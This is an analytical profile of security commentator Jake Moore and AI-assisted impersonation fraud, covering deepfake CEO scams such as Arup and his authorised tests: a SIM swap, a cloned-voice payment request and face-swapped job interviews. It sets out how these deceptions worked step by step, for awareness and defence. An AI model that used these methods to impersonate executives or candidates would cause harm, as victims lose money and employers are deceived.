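# Jake Moore on AI-enabled social engineering and CEO fraud

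## Who is Jake Moore, and what kind of evidence are his remarks?

Jake Moore is a British cybersecurity commentator and a former police digital-forensics investigator. He is global cybersecurity advisor at ESET, a European security company with its UK office in Bournemouth. Reporters often call him when criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to imitate someone's voice, face or writing. He also carries out such deceptions himself as tests, with permission from someone in charge at the target organisation. According to his *Speaker* page at Leading Authorities, a speakers' bureau, he comments for the BBC, Sky News and CNN and is the resident cybersecurity expert on ITV's *Good Morning Britain*.

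### From filing assistant to spokesperson

Short biographies, such as the *Jake Moore* profile on ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity, credit Moore with 14 years of investigating computer crime for the police. This slightly simplifies the career he described to the journalist Eleanor Dallaway, who interviewed him over a four-hour lunch about four years after he joined ESET. Moore studied mathematics and statistics, then applied for nine jobs with the police and got no interviews. The head of human resources eventually offered him a post as a filing assistant at £10,000 a year, on condition that he stop sending in his CV. He talked his way into analysing crime patterns, and after two or three years he joined the force's new high-tech crime unit, now the Digital Forensics Unit, which recovers evidence from phones and computers. He stayed nine years, the last two as its head. His final police job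 was advising businesses and the public on cybercrime.

Roughly nine of Moore's 14 years with the police were spent on forensic work. According to ITPro's *Jake Moore, Eset* biography, he investigated hundreds of crimes between 2009 and 2016 and spent much of his time in Crown Court. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jake Moore* entry says the offences ranged "from fraud to murder". But he left the police in 2018, about a year after the word "deepfake" first appeared, so little of what he says about AI fraud can come from police casework.

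His own explanation for leaving deserves some care too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Q&A* he recalled that courts once called him as an expert witness several times a month, and that by the end of 2017 he had gone a whole year without a summons. He put this down to encryption and to anonymous browsers such as Tor, which left investigators with less to find. That may well be right about policing in general. By ITPro's dates, though, his forensic casework had ended in 2016, and an officer who now spends his days advising local companies would get fewer summonses anyway. (He also told Dallaway that he needed more money.)

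### The frauds and their names

Moore's subject is social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over money, access or information rather than breaking into a system. For example, a stranger might carry a large box to a locked office door and wait for someone to hold the door open. Most people encounter social engineering as phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender in messages to obtain money, passwords or access. The standard example is an email that looks like a bank's and links to a copy of the bank's login page.

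CEO fraud is a payment scam, mostly carried out by email, in which a criminal poses as a senior executive and tells an employee to transfer money. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the criminal either gets into the company's email system or fakes the sender's address, then sends someone in the finance team what seems to be an urgent request from the boss to pay a new account. This doesn't require AI. UK Finance counted 197 confirmed cases in 2025, with losses of £5.6 million. CEO fraud was the rarest of the eight payment scams it tracks but had the highest average loss, at just over £28,000 per case.

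AI can help with the imitation. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its annual account of internet crime complaints, describes chatbots that quickly write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name and cloned voices used to request wire transfers.

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or audio that makes a person appear to say or do something they did not. Palmer (2026) explains in *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* that the term combines "deep learning" and "fake". A typical early deepfake was a video of a politician saying something ridiculous. A voice clone is a synthetic copy of a person's voice, made from recordings, that can speak any text. A criminal can use one to call a grandmother and sound like her grandson, in tears and needing money at once. This is called a family emergency scam. The FBI calls it a "distress"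 scam, and victims reported losing more than $5 million to such scams in 2025.

In a SIM swap, a criminal takes over someone's phone number by having it moved to another SIM card. A criminal who persuades your phone company that your handset was stolen can then receive your text messages, including the codes that websites send to confirm a login.

### Tricks that came before the AI tools

Moore most often returns to the idea that trust is the weak point. In 2026 he described getting through job interviews behind an AI-generated face, and said on *Meta sees everything, Copy Fail, and a deepfake gets hired*, an episode of the podcast Smashing Security, that "what we are really looking at here is just trust". He told HCAMag in *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*, "We can't just trust things at face value."

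He was working on this idea well before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Shortly after he joined ESET, he got permission to break into a police station. By his account to Dallaway, he dressed as a detective and carried a box to hide that his lanyard had no badge. A man tapped a key to send the lift up for him. A former acquaintance then recognised him and walked him back to the foyer, so he took the stairs instead, pretending to be on the phone, and people held the doors for him. He picked up a laptop whose encryption key was on a sticker underneath. Then he convinced the IT helpdesk that he was the head of professional standards, and it gave him access to that officer's account.

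The SIM swap he wrote up for WeLiveSecurity (2021) was just as low-tech. The victim was an old school friend, "Paul", an estate agent who had agreed to let Moore try to hack him. Moore took Paul's number from the agency's website and found the family's birthdays on Instagram and Facebook. He rang a phone company, which happened to be the right one, and its agent asked for two digits of Paul's PIN. Moore first tried 1 and 1, because Paul's son was born in 2011, but they were wrong. The agent let him try again, and 8 and 2, for Paul's birth year, worked. Within two hours Moore had the number. He used it to receive a reset code for Paul's website, then put a large smiling photograph of himself on the front page.

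Moore drew a narrower lesson from this at the time than he might now. He gave advice about PINs and login codes but said nothing general about trust, even though the caller succeeded mainly because the agent was willing to believe their distress and allow a second guess. WeLiveSecurity's *Jake Moore* page lists similar articles from early 2021, about scam text messages and criminals who manage well without advanced methods.

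His best-known test of this period began with a bet. ITPro's *What are you giving away on social media?* reports that the chief executive of a Dorset firm invited Moore to a debate on internet security and bet that Moore could not hack him. Moore replied that he could even get the man's shoe size. With three weeks to carry out the hack, he made a LinkedIn profile for a fictitious woman with a computer-generated face and a job at ITV. It drew about 2,000 followers in two weeks.

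The chief executive was on his guard, so Moore wrote to his personal assistant, posing as a producer he had invented. The producer said ITV was planning a programme on how digital marketing firms were coping with GDPR, the European data-protection law. She mentioned that she had studied in Bournemouth and asked for a quick answer. The assistant said yes and agreed to pass on a form. It asked for a name, address and date of birth, then for sexual orientation, disability and ethnic origin. It also asked for a shoe size, claiming sponsorship by the shoe chain Clarks, and for a password to set up an ITV account. The answers came back in about 15 minutes. The password was "Tottenhamhotspurs84", and Moore had already worked out from public Facebook posts that his target supported Tottenham and was born in 1984.

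The man knew an attack was coming and who it was coming from, but he filled in the form because it reached him through his own assistant. It's less clear how useful the password was. The form asked for one to open a new account, and Moore doesn't log in anywhere with it in either published version of the story. A password made of a football club and a birth year is weak wherever its owner uses it, but that isn't evidence of a break-in.

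Moore used the fake woman "Jessica" again in 2022, in a test that Infosecurity Magazine reported from a talk he gave that October. The chief information security officer of a large Bournemouth law firm had heard him tell the first story. She asked him to try Jessica on her colleagues and supplied their names. Moore gave Jessica an Instagram account and changed her career from television to law. Of the people he approached, 65% accepted her on LinkedIn and 80% on Instagram. Jessica then wrote that she was thinking of applying to the firm and wondered what "the vibe" was like. Three men replied quickly and began to flirt. Moore sent them a link to the job, then some PDF and ZIP files, and all three clicked.

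The men gave away no passwords this time, but they opened files from a stranger on their work computers, which would have been enough for an attack if the files had carried malicious software. The three sat next to each other and had been telling each other about Jessica. They then blocked her and confessed to the security officer, who rang Moore to ask whether he was behind it.

The two magazines disagree about the earlier test. In ITPro's version, Moore built the profile after the bet and revealed the trick on stage in a room full of employees. In Infosecurity Magazine's version, he had made the profile months before with no target in mind, and the event was online. Both versions share the core elements of the assistant, the ITV form and the password. The story seems to have changed in retelling rather than been invented, but its smaller details are unreliable.

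### Quotes, articles and staged attacks

Much of what the public hears from Moore is a sentence or two in a news story. He told Infosecurity Magazine in the Q&A that he may have "as little as 15 minutes" to respond to a threat he has never seen. When news breaks of a case such as the video-call fraud at the engineering firm Arup, an outside commentator usually knows little beyond what the press has reported. The police and the victim have the recordings, the emails and the bank records. A quote from Moore that day is decent evidence of how a known trick works and of what he believed at the time. It can't establish that the criminal in that case used a voice clone, and if the first reports were wrong about that, the quote will repeat the mistake.

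His own articles and talks are better evidence, because he has room to explain what he did. The SIM swap article is specific enough that a phone company could check its procedures against it. But Moore chooses the stories, and ESET publishes the articles. He told Dallaway that he bases all his blogs on real events and spends months perfecting them, and that he judges a message by whether his wife would care about it and act on it. That's a sensible way to write a warning, but it favours vivid cases over typical ones. The talks are partly performance. The National Cyber Security Show's *Jake Moore* page lists an April 2025 session on hacking facial recognition and an April 2026 session on the deepfake interview. On the podcast a few days after the second talk, Moore held back the end of one story because he was still telling it at conferences.

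The staged attacks are the strongest evidence that social engineering can work. If Moore gets a password out of a chief executive who is expecting him, then it can be done despite human caution. The attacks are weaker evidence of how often it would work. The law firm percentages come without the number of people they are based on, so 65% could mean 13 people or 130. Some of his targets were friends or acquaintances, he prepared for weeks, and for the Dorset and Bournemouth tests he had local knowledge that a criminal abroad would have to look up. There is also no public list of the attempts that failed.

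Surveys and crime figures are needed to show how common such deception is. In one survey, announced by the University of Portsmouth and led by the criminologist Mark Button, more than half of the professionals questioned did not feel confident of spotting a fake profile. That fits with Jessica's success, although the survey measured confidence, and people can overestimate or underestimate their own ability.

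### ESET's interest

Moore is not a neutral party, because he works for ESET, which sells security products. He has spoken openly about how he got the job: in 2018 he invited ESET's UK managing director for coffee and proposed that he could build the company's "brand and trust". According to a marketing consultancy's admiring post, *Lessons from Jake Moore, the WHO behind ESET’s awesome content*, IT professionals already liked ESET, but the company wanted the British public to know its name, and Moore's experiments helped it achieve that. ESET also sponsored the Smashing Security episode on which he described his 2026 test. The host read out an ESET advertisement during the show and ended the interview by pointing listeners to the company's products. Moore also brought up the products himself when discussing AI as a defence.

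His police background is part of his commercial value to ESET. He told Dallaway that one reason to stay there was that the police was still "only one job away", which helps him earn people's trust. He described the advice he used to give businesses for the police as "unbiased" and said he wasn't selling anything. Infosecurity Magazine's biography uses the same word for his work at ESET, where it fits less well because ESET sells security software.

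Much of his advice, however, would earn ESET nothing. After the SIM swap he told readers to keep birthdays out of their PINs and to get login codes from an authenticator app or a physical key instead of by text message. On the sponsored podcast he recommended an old-fashioned phone call and meeting job candidates in person, and he was doubtful about software that claims to detect deepfakes. If his job does bias him, it more likely affects his sense of how large the threat is and how fast it is growing, since a security company does better when people are worried.

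## What has he said about criminals who impersonate executives?

In 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to criminals after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams*, a guide from the chartered accountants' body, says this is considered the first case of its kind. According to Conrad, in *AI deepfake fools CEO into transferring a quarter of a million euros*, the caller had tried the company three times and wanted the money sent to a Hungarian supplier's account within the hour. The victim recognised his boss's German accent and the "melody" of his voice. The money then went to Mexico and on to several other places.

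All public information about this case comes from the insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether the caller used a voice clone or was just a good mimic. Accounts of the pretext also differ, and in ICAEW's version the money was for closing an acquisition. Still, this was the only similar case reporters could cite when they asked Moore about the next one.

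### A director's voice in the UAE

The next one came to light in October 2021, when Forbes reported on a US court filing about a theft in the United Arab Emirates. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* dates the events to 15 January 2020. A bank branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the director of a large company, whom he had spoken to before. He also had emails that seemed to come from the company and its lawyer. According to Gizmodo's *Bank Robbers in the Middle East Reportedly ‘Cloned’ Someone’s Voice*, the call and emails convinced him that the company was in the middle of a $35 million deal, and he began moving its money to new accounts.

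Investigators in Dubai concluded that the criminals had used "deep voice" technology to imitate the director and that as many as 17 people took part. About $400,000 ended up in two accounts at Centennial Bank in the United States. In the filing, the Emirati authorities asked for help with the American part of the case.

Forbes asked Moore for a comment, and other outlets reprinted parts of it. In the part Gizmodo used, he called audio and visual deepfakes "potentially incredibly dangerous" and a huge threat to data, money and businesses. He said the world was "on the cusp of malicious actors shifting expertise and resources" into using them on people who don't know that such technology exists. Newser's *Scammers Clone Exec's Voice, Steal $35M From Bank* used another part, in which he said that manipulating audio was easier than faking video and that there would be more of it.

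His point about audio was well supported. Both known cases were phone calls, where a caller only has to imitate a voice and people expect it to sound a little off. "On the cusp" was a forecast, which is harder to support with two cases, one of which nobody outside the insurer could examine. Only fraud figures from later years can test it.

The filing is also weaker evidence of a voice clone than the headlines suggested. The Emirati authorities wrote it to obtain evidence from abroad, and such a request has to describe the crime but not prove how the criminals produced the voice. Commsrisk was careful to write that the police "claim" the cloning took place.

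The manager seemed to have independent confirmation of the deal from a familiar voice, a company's email and a lawyer's email, but the criminals supplied all three. A second-channel check confirms a request by a separate route, such as a phone number already known to be genuine, and it only works if the person checking chooses the route. If the manager had called the director back on the number in the bank's own records, the quality of the voice clone would hardly have mattered. The comments that Gizmodo and Newser reprinted are about the technology and leave out the emails. That may be due to the reporters' choice of quotes, but it makes AI seem more important to the fraud than it was.

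Strictly speaking, this wasn't CEO fraud, because the manager worked for the bank and thought he was serving a customer. ICAEW's guide says he answered a call from his own head office, which doesn't match the other accounts. A bank manager has less reason to fear a customer than a clerk has to fear a finance chief, so if anything the case shows that impersonation can work even when the person being impersonated has little authority over the victim.

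### The Arup meeting

By early 2024 criminals were also using video, as in a fraud at the Hong Kong office of Arup. The London-based engineering and design firm has more than 18,000 employees, and its work includes the Sydney Opera House.

The scam began when someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office emailed an employee an invitation to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but set aside the doubts and joined the call.

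The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* describes an encrypted meeting with four to six staff. The "chief financial officer" spent most of it giving investment instructions and then left in a hurry. The employee, a clerk according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2024), made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five local bank accounts within a week. The clerk realised what had happened only after speaking to head office. The money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

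Police announced the case on 4 February without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

Early accounts of the meeting differ. RTHK reported that the clerk was the only real person in it, while The Standard reported that, according to police, other employees had also received instructions to attend. Both could be true if the others stayed away, but neither outlet explains the difference. The Standard also reported that the criminals used WhatsApp messages, emails and one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff to make the story more believable. So the fraud was a campaign over several days, with the meeting in the middle.

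### Was the meeting live?

The Hong Kong police thought from the start that the fraudster had used prepared videos rather than impersonating people live on the call with the clerk. "I believe the fraudster downloaded videos in advance," acting senior superintendent Baron Chan said at the February briefing, adding that the fraudster had then used AI to give them fake voices. According to RTHK, the videos came from genuine past online conferences.

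The Hong Kong government gave a firmer account in *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator dated 26 June 2024. In it, the Secretary for Security, Tang Ping-keung, described a case that is plainly Arup's, though he didn't name the firm. He said the meeting was pre-recorded and that "there was actually no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". The police believed the criminals had made it from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. After giving the order, the fake finance chief ended the meeting on some pretext, and the criminals sent further payment instructions by instant message.

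Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the cybercrime bureau, gave The Standard a convincing explanation of how a recording could get a clerk to make 15 bank transfers. Subordinates don't usually interrupt their supervisors, so a boss who talks without pause and then rushes off seems busy rather than fake. The hurry also leaves no time for questions, which a recording couldn't have answered. Once the clerk believed the meeting was real, the scammers could do the rest with ordinary typed messages.

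The official account is probably right, but the police may have had to infer much of it. They were still investigating when Tang wrote his reply, and no arrests or recoveries have been publicly reported since. Without a suspect's computer, investigators would have had to rely largely on the clerk's memory and whatever messages and files were left. Tang's statement also covers only the group meeting. The Standard reported that the criminals held one-to-one video calls with other staff. If so, some of those calls might have involved live conversation, but no official has said how they were done.

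A second Hong Kong case makes the explanation more plausible. On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee then joined a video meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes, and the impostor told them to transfer almost HK$4 million. The police again believed that the criminals had altered public videos and played them during the meeting, apparently without the employee noticing.

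This fits well with what Moore said about audio in 2021. If Baron Chan's description is correct, the criminals used real footage and faked the audio, which was easier than generating moving faces from nothing.

### Moore's own version of the trick

Moore doesn't seem to have commented on Arup in the press, either in February 2024 or when the company identified itself as the victim in May. He may have discussed it in talks or on ESET's blog. His later general remarks describe much the same crime.

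Late in 2024, Moore spoke to the Irish business site ThinkBusiness before a security conference. He described criminals who take a chief executive's voice from videos the executive has published and use it on the company's finance chief. He said staff can be "duped to cut those corners" even at a firm that forbids payments to anyone who isn't on an internal list. He thought that "probably most people would be fooled by that". His evidence was his own test, which he called anecdotal and uses in a talk to show how to steal a voice and then money.

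Moore was still talking mainly about voices at this point, ten months after the Arup meeting. He turned to video in an interview with HCAMag after his June 2026 talk. By then he had got through job interviews using a swapped face. He said that if he joined a Zoom call looking and sounding like a company's chief executive, "there's a good chance" that the person on the other end "will do as I say". He called this a major threat and said he didn't think many people knew about it yet.

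The second half of that statement is weaker, because the threat isn't new. By then the Arup case had been international news for more than two years, and the Hong Kong police had warned the public about fake group meetings in February 2024. Moore may have meant that the threat is new to people outside his own trade. Earlier that year, he told Cluley in *Smashing Security podcast #466* that people in security know about fake job candidates, but people in human resources often don't. That's believable, and accounts clerks may be just as unaware of fake executives.

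The Arup case supports Moore's point about obedience and extends it. He imagines a criminal who is present on the call and can answer questions and react to doubt. The Arup criminals probably could do none of that, yet they still got HK$200 million from someone who had been suspicious of the first email. The video seems to have convinced the victim when the email hadn't, and a good live imitation would probably be at least as convincing.

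A more senior victim, a finance director in Singapore, joined a Zoom meeting in March 2025 with his chief executive and others, all of them deepfakes according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). Someone posing as a lawyer also wrote to him. On 26 March he transferred more than US$499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another local corporate account, and the criminals moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong. When they asked for another US$1.4 million the next day, he realised it was a scam and alerted the bank at once. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered over S$670,000, about the whole amount. The Arup clerk, by contrast, had kept paying for up to a week. Moore's remark covers only whether the victim obeys, but how soon the victim becomes suspicious can matter just as much to the company.

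### When the target didn't obey

Two attempts in 2024 failed. In May the press reported that criminals had imitated Mark Read, then chief executive of the advertising company WPP, on a Teams call but had got nothing. In July a caller imitated Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive on the other end asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, which was *Decalogue of Complexity*, by Alberto Felice De Toni. The call ended abruptly, according to a report in Fortune (2024) based on unnamed sources.

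Moore claimed only "a good chance", so these failures don't refute him. But they do show that his sentence leaves out two advantages the Ferrari executive had. He talked to his chief executive often enough to know a private fact, and he felt able to quiz him about it. A clerk in Hong Kong who gets orders from a finance chief in London may have neither advantage. Rank alone doesn't explain the difference, because the finance director in Singapore was senior and still paid.

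Three successes and two failures don't show that the trick works 60% of the time. A company that has lost millions may have to go to the police, while one whose employee hung up on a strange caller can forget about it. Some victims surely pay and keep quiet. Moore doesn't try to turn "a good chance" into a number, and nobody could, because nobody knows how many such calls criminals make.

The largest of these cases has since given some support to his remark about cutting corners. In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over a scheme worth $129 million. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* that they allegedly used AI to imitate the voices or images of executives at numerous firms and of lawyers at major law firms. Usually, a fake chief executive first asked an employee, usually in accounts, for help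 with a confidential transaction. The "chief executive" then told the employee to contact outside lawyers supposedly handling the deal, one of whom gave the order to wire the money.

This is close to what happened in the UAE almost seven years earlier, except that the lawyer is now on the phone instead of only in the emails. The call can also fool a careful employee, who checks the story with a second person and hears it confirmed. According to the prosecutors, the defendant who played most of the lawyers kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", meant to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with their colleagues. No court has tested these allegations yet, but the script makes sense as a precaution, since a conversation with head office exposed the fraud at Arup.

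## What did his own staged attacks show, and what defences does he draw from them?

In 2023 Moore staged a small CEO fraud by copying a company director's voice. Within 16 minutes, the company's finance director had paid £250 into Moore's personal account. His earlier tests had relied on disguises, fake profiles and phone calls in his own voice. Since the 2023 test, he has made a deepfake video of a recruitment boss and applied for jobs as people who don't exist.

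### The £250 voice message

A colleague cloned Moore's voice as a joke, and the result was so good that Moore decided to try the same software on a business. In his ESET article (2023), he describes asking a contact, "Harry", for permission to attack Harry's company. Harry often posts short promotional videos on YouTube, which gave Moore enough speech to produce a clone within a few minutes.

Harry also let Moore take over his WhatsApp account through a SIM swap. While Harry was at a business lunch on a nearby island, Moore sent a voice message from Harry's account to "Sally", the finance director. In it, the fake Harry mentioned where he was, asked her to pay "the floor plan guy" and promised to send the bank details separately. Sally paid, and Moore later refunded the money.

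Moore gave three reasons for his success: the phone number was Harry's, the story matched what Harry was doing that day, and the voice sounded like him. Sally said afterwards that this had been "more than enough" verification. Moore turned the test into a talk, which Leading Authorities advertises under the title "Your Voice is My Password".

That title probably overstates the voice's role. The message arrived in Sally's existing WhatsApp thread with Harry, and £250 for a contractor is an ordinary expense. A typed request might well have worked too, but Moore didn't try one, so his test doesn't show how much the voice added. The voice would matter more if the request were large or odd enough to make Sally hesitate.

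A recorded message also suited the technology of the time, because Sally, much like the clerk at Arup, only had to listen. Kiri Addison of the security company Mimecast said that software still generated cloned speech too slowly for a natural conversation (quoted in O'Flaherty, 2024, *Voice Cloning*).

O'Flaherty also describes a real attack on the security company Zscaler. A sales director took a call in the voice of the chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, whose picture appeared on the screen. The call cut out after a few words. The criminals then blamed poor coverage in a WhatsApp message and eventually asked for help moving money to a bank in Singapore. The sales director asked a manager, who sensed that something was wrong and alerted the security team. The criminals had built the voice from Chaudhry's public speeches, so it may have been about as good as Harry's, but their request was strange.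 This is only one failed attack, but it suggests that the floor plan and the lunch contributed a lot to Moore's success.

Harry's consent made the test easier in one respect. A SIM swap cuts off the real owner's phone, and a director who hadn't agreed to it might have noticed and warned the office. But a director at lunch might also have gone 16 minutes without looking at their phone.

### Jason Gault's office and LinkedIn account

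For a more ambitious test, Moore needed a company boss who would let him take over their identity. According to it-sa 365, the online platform of a German security trade fair, nobody he knew was willing until he persuaded Jason Gault, who runs a British recruitment agency with about 40 employees. The test probably happened before late September 2024. International Security Expo's *The Rise of the Clones* (2024) describes a talk Moore gave that month about cloned entry cards, hacked CCTV, deepfakes and misinformation.

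The test began with a bet that Moore could get into Gault's office. He secretly copied Gault's staff card, walked in and posed in front of the security cameras, and nobody stopped him. He then asked an employee to photograph him with his feet up on the boardroom table, and sent Gault the picture. This part of the test needed no AI. It worked much as his visit to the police station had, because people assumed that a man already inside belonged there.

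Next, Moore asked if he could try to hack Gault's LinkedIn account. He got in quickly, and Gault, who was about to go on holiday to Tenerife, agreed to let him have the account for 48 hours. Moore made a deepfake video in which Gault, a keen racing cyclist, announced that he was going to cycle to Australia. The Spanish restaurant behind him and the group of cyclists there were also fake.

Figures for how many of Gault's contacts believed the video are hard to find. Even a high number would be weak evidence about fraud, because people risk nothing by believing that a keen cyclist has planned a mad ride. Moore wanted to learn, among other things, whether he could steal money this way, and someone who would congratulate Gault on his trip might still refuse to send him £10,000.

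Moore's control of the account is more worrying than the video, because people judge a post partly by whose account it comes from, and this account was real. But Moore had 48 undisturbed hours because Gault gave them to him. A criminal would have to hope that the owner didn't see the post or hear about it from a friend.

### Jack and Jackie Morris

Moore's best-known recent tests used a face swap, software that replaces the face in a video with another, in some versions during a live call. He got the idea from a headline about a company that had accidentally hired a North Korean cybercriminal. He invented Jack Morris, who had taught for 14 years and wanted a career in IT. Moore gave him an AI-generated face, a CV, a LinkedIn profile and a forged passport, and spoke as Jack in his own voice.

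Two people interviewed Jack by video, one from human resources and one from IT. One of them and another man from IT held the second interview, where Jack had to give a presentation, which a chatbot wrote. A few days later the firm offered him the sales job at £38,000 a year.

Moore said on Smashing Security that his chief product officer at ESET was not impressed, telling him that he had only put another face on top of his own and had "the gift of the gab" anyway. The officer suggested trying it as a woman. The new persona, Jackie Morris, needed a different voice, build and hair as well as a different face. Moore gave her an Instagram account with beach photographs of a husband and a dog, and made Jack the husband.

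Jackie applied for a fixed-term marketing job paying £30,000. Of 262 applicants, four got interviews, and Jackie got the offer. According to HCAMag, a second program listened to the live interview and suggested answers whenever Moore didn't have one. The interviewer told Jackie she was impressed by how well Jackie knew her stuff.

Jackie beat 261 people in this test, the figure headlines tend to mention, but the employer rejected 258 of them before the interviews, when it had seen only Jackie's written application and perhaps her online profiles. She beat the other three using the live deepfake and a program that supplied her answers. An invented CV that reaches a shortlist of four is also a problem for employers, but a different one that doesn't involve face-swapping.

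Accounts differ on how long the preparation took. According to HCAMag, Moore built Jack in a matter of hours and Jackie in four months. In *Beating 261 competitors*, Sievers (2026) reports, from a talk Moore gave at an ESET conference, that Jack (there called "Jack Moore") took four months and Jackie another four. On the podcast, Moore said Jackie took five months. He also said he had started playing with face swaps a couple of years earlier, when the results looked obviously fake.

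These versions could all be roughly true if the "hours" cover Jack's documents and profiles and the months cover learning the technology. HCAMag also stresses that the software was cheap, at $50 for the voice and nothing for the face, but those figures exclude a powerful computer and Moore's time. A criminal starting from scratch would also need that time, although a gang could then use what it had learned for hundreds of applications.

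The accounts also disagree about whether anyone at the company knew from the start. On the podcast, Moore said he wanted "permission from the top" and, before putting Jack's papers together, got it from a chief executive he knew. In Sievers's version, Moore told the managing director only after Jack had won an interview and Moore had begun to worry that he might be committing a crime. If Sievers is right, Moore started without permission, but the application is better evidence because it reached the interview stage without inside help.

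The interviewers knew nothing in either version, and Moore never told them. He said on the podcast that the chief executive had wanted to tell them, but Moore argued against it because they might feel silly. He now uses the interviews in his talks, with the faces blurred and the voices changed. HCAMag reports that neither firm ever learned of the trick, but that can't be quite right for Jack's, because its boss knew about it.

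For Jackie's employer it may be exactly right. Neither HCAMag nor Sievers mentions anyone there giving permission. If nobody did, Moore dropped a condition he had kept to with Harry and Gault. He also took one of four interview places for a job he was never going to do.

### What a few successes can prove

Moore's test suggests that someone can get through two live interviews behind a false face, but as with his earlier tests, the success rate is unknown. He said on the podcast that he "tried everywhere" as Jackie and got a few interviews, but he didn't say how many employers turned her down. *The Deepfake Interview* (2026), Tech Show London's description of a talk he gave in March, reports that he passed interviews "not once, but repeatedly", which is true, though he has described only two job offers.

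Moore also had no comparison group. To find out what the face swap contributed, he would have had to send the same invented CV to similar employers and attend some of the interviews with his own face. He might have done just as well in those, since he is a professional speaker who works for a security company and Jack was applying for a job in IT sales.

Experiments with more participants can fill some of the gaps in Moore's tests. In *AI-Powered Spearphishing Cyber Attacks*, Kemp, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2025) found that 66% of participants failed to identify AI-generated audio as fake, compared with 43% for video. This fits Moore's 2021 remark that audio was easier to fake. These figures don't measure how often fraud succeeds, because someone can be fooled by a voice and still refuse to pay. Moore's tests are more realistic on this point, since Sally sent real money and two employers made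 real offers.

### Checking payments and people

After the voice test, Moore advised companies to confirm payment requests with the person who supposedly made them, require two employees to approve a transfer whenever possible, and not take shortcuts with their own policies. ESET's *How can voice cloning and WhatsApp be used for fraud?*, a later retelling of the test, repeats this advice.

The advice to check through a second channel might not have saved Sally. If she had rung Harry's usual number, the call would have reached Moore, because he had taken over the number. She would have needed to avoid Harry's phone altogether, such as by ringing the restaurant or someone at lunch with him.

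Approval by two people would probably have been more reliable, as long as the second person asked their own questions. Someone who only listened to the same voice message would have heard the same convincing version of Harry. At Zscaler, the manager stopped the fraud by thinking about the request itself.

Moore's main advice for hiring is to meet the candidate in person before the process ends. If the candidate lives too far away, he suggests paying a third party to meet them in their own country and check their documents, an idea he heard from a large retail company. He calls this a small extra cost. An in-person check would very likely have stopped Jack and Jackie, whose forged passports only had to look right on a webcam.

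Meeting someone in person rules out a face swap but won't necessarily expose an impostor. Moore walked around a police station dressed as a detective and put his feet on Gault's boardroom table, both times in full view of other people. The document check therefore matters as much as the meeting.

Sievers describes a company that checked a new employee's CV, background and references but still hired a fraudster, who began uploading malware as soon as his work laptop arrived. The company said it responded within minutes. The damage was small because new employees there start with limited access. Moore's hiring advice is mostly about keeping such people out, and limited access reduces the damage when one is hired anyway.

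He also recommends training, and told O'Flaherty that it should include "fun, war gaming style" tests. This is slightly at odds with his decision not to tell Jack's interviewers that they had been tested. He meant it kindly, and compared the situation with phishing exercises that leave people feeling bad about having clicked on a link. But the three interviewers, who could have learned most from the test, learned nothing from it unless they have seen one of his talks.

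### Why he distrusts detection

Moore told HCAMag that he had eventually fooled every detection tool he tried. On the podcast he said that a tool may catch a fake today but pass a better one as a "genuine video" a few months later. This could be worse than having no tool, because a reassured interviewer is likely to stop looking for signs of a fake. He would rather have software that confirms who is on the call, for instance through the participants' phones.

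He was slightly more positive about detection tools at the RSAC 2026 security conference in San Francisco. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026*, he said the tools were improving but still made mistakes, including false alarms about genuine people. He recommended combining several signals, such as a person's device, location and a login credential stored in hardware. He also described using a fabricated identity to get past a bank's automatic face check and open an account, which he immediately closed and reported to the bank.

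Moore has a similar objection to visual tests. He thinks that once a test becomes famous, people find a way round it. In 2025 Dawid Moczadlo, co-founder of Vidoc Security, interviewed an applicant whose face looked "weird". According to HRD's *Warning over fake AI jobseeker after 'messed up' interview*, he asked the man to put his hands in front of his face, and later posted the recording on LinkedIn. Moore said on the podcast that a hand near the face would have exposed him a year earlier, but his newer software could cope with it.

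That's a good argument against trusting an applicant who passes, but a weaker one against using the test at all, because a failure still gives the interviewer useful information. Visible faults sometimes give real impostors away. Fortune (2025) describes a recruiter, Liporazzi, who insisted that an applicant with a supposedly broken camera turn it on. The eyes and mouth then moved unnaturally, and the edges of the face were distorted. But ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) reports that Jason Rebholz was almost taken in by a fake candidate, despite having researched deepfakes for years.

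ESET's guide, *How to detect deepfakes*, is much more hopeful about spotting them, promising that readers will soon "be able to spot a deepfake from miles away!" It lists signs such as overly smooth skin, flickering edges, misaligned eyes, odd blinking and speech that doesn't match the lips. It also recommends detection tools and advises companies to build them into their publishing work. Sievers attributes the guide to Moore, although the only expert quoted in it is ESET's director of AI, Juraj Jánošík.

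The opening promise contradicts what Moore said in 2026. Jánošík also undermines it, as he expects that within a few years at most even experienced users will find AI-made content very hard to recognise. The guide says detection tools reach up to 98% accuracy on existing datasets, but acknowledges that newer fakes can evade them.

The rest of the guide is easier to reconcile with Moore's advice. It is mainly for people who find a suspicious clip online and can rewatch it, search for the original or consult a fact-checker. An interviewer on a live call can do little of that. The signs can still give an interviewer reason to check further, but their absence doesn't prove that the call is genuine.

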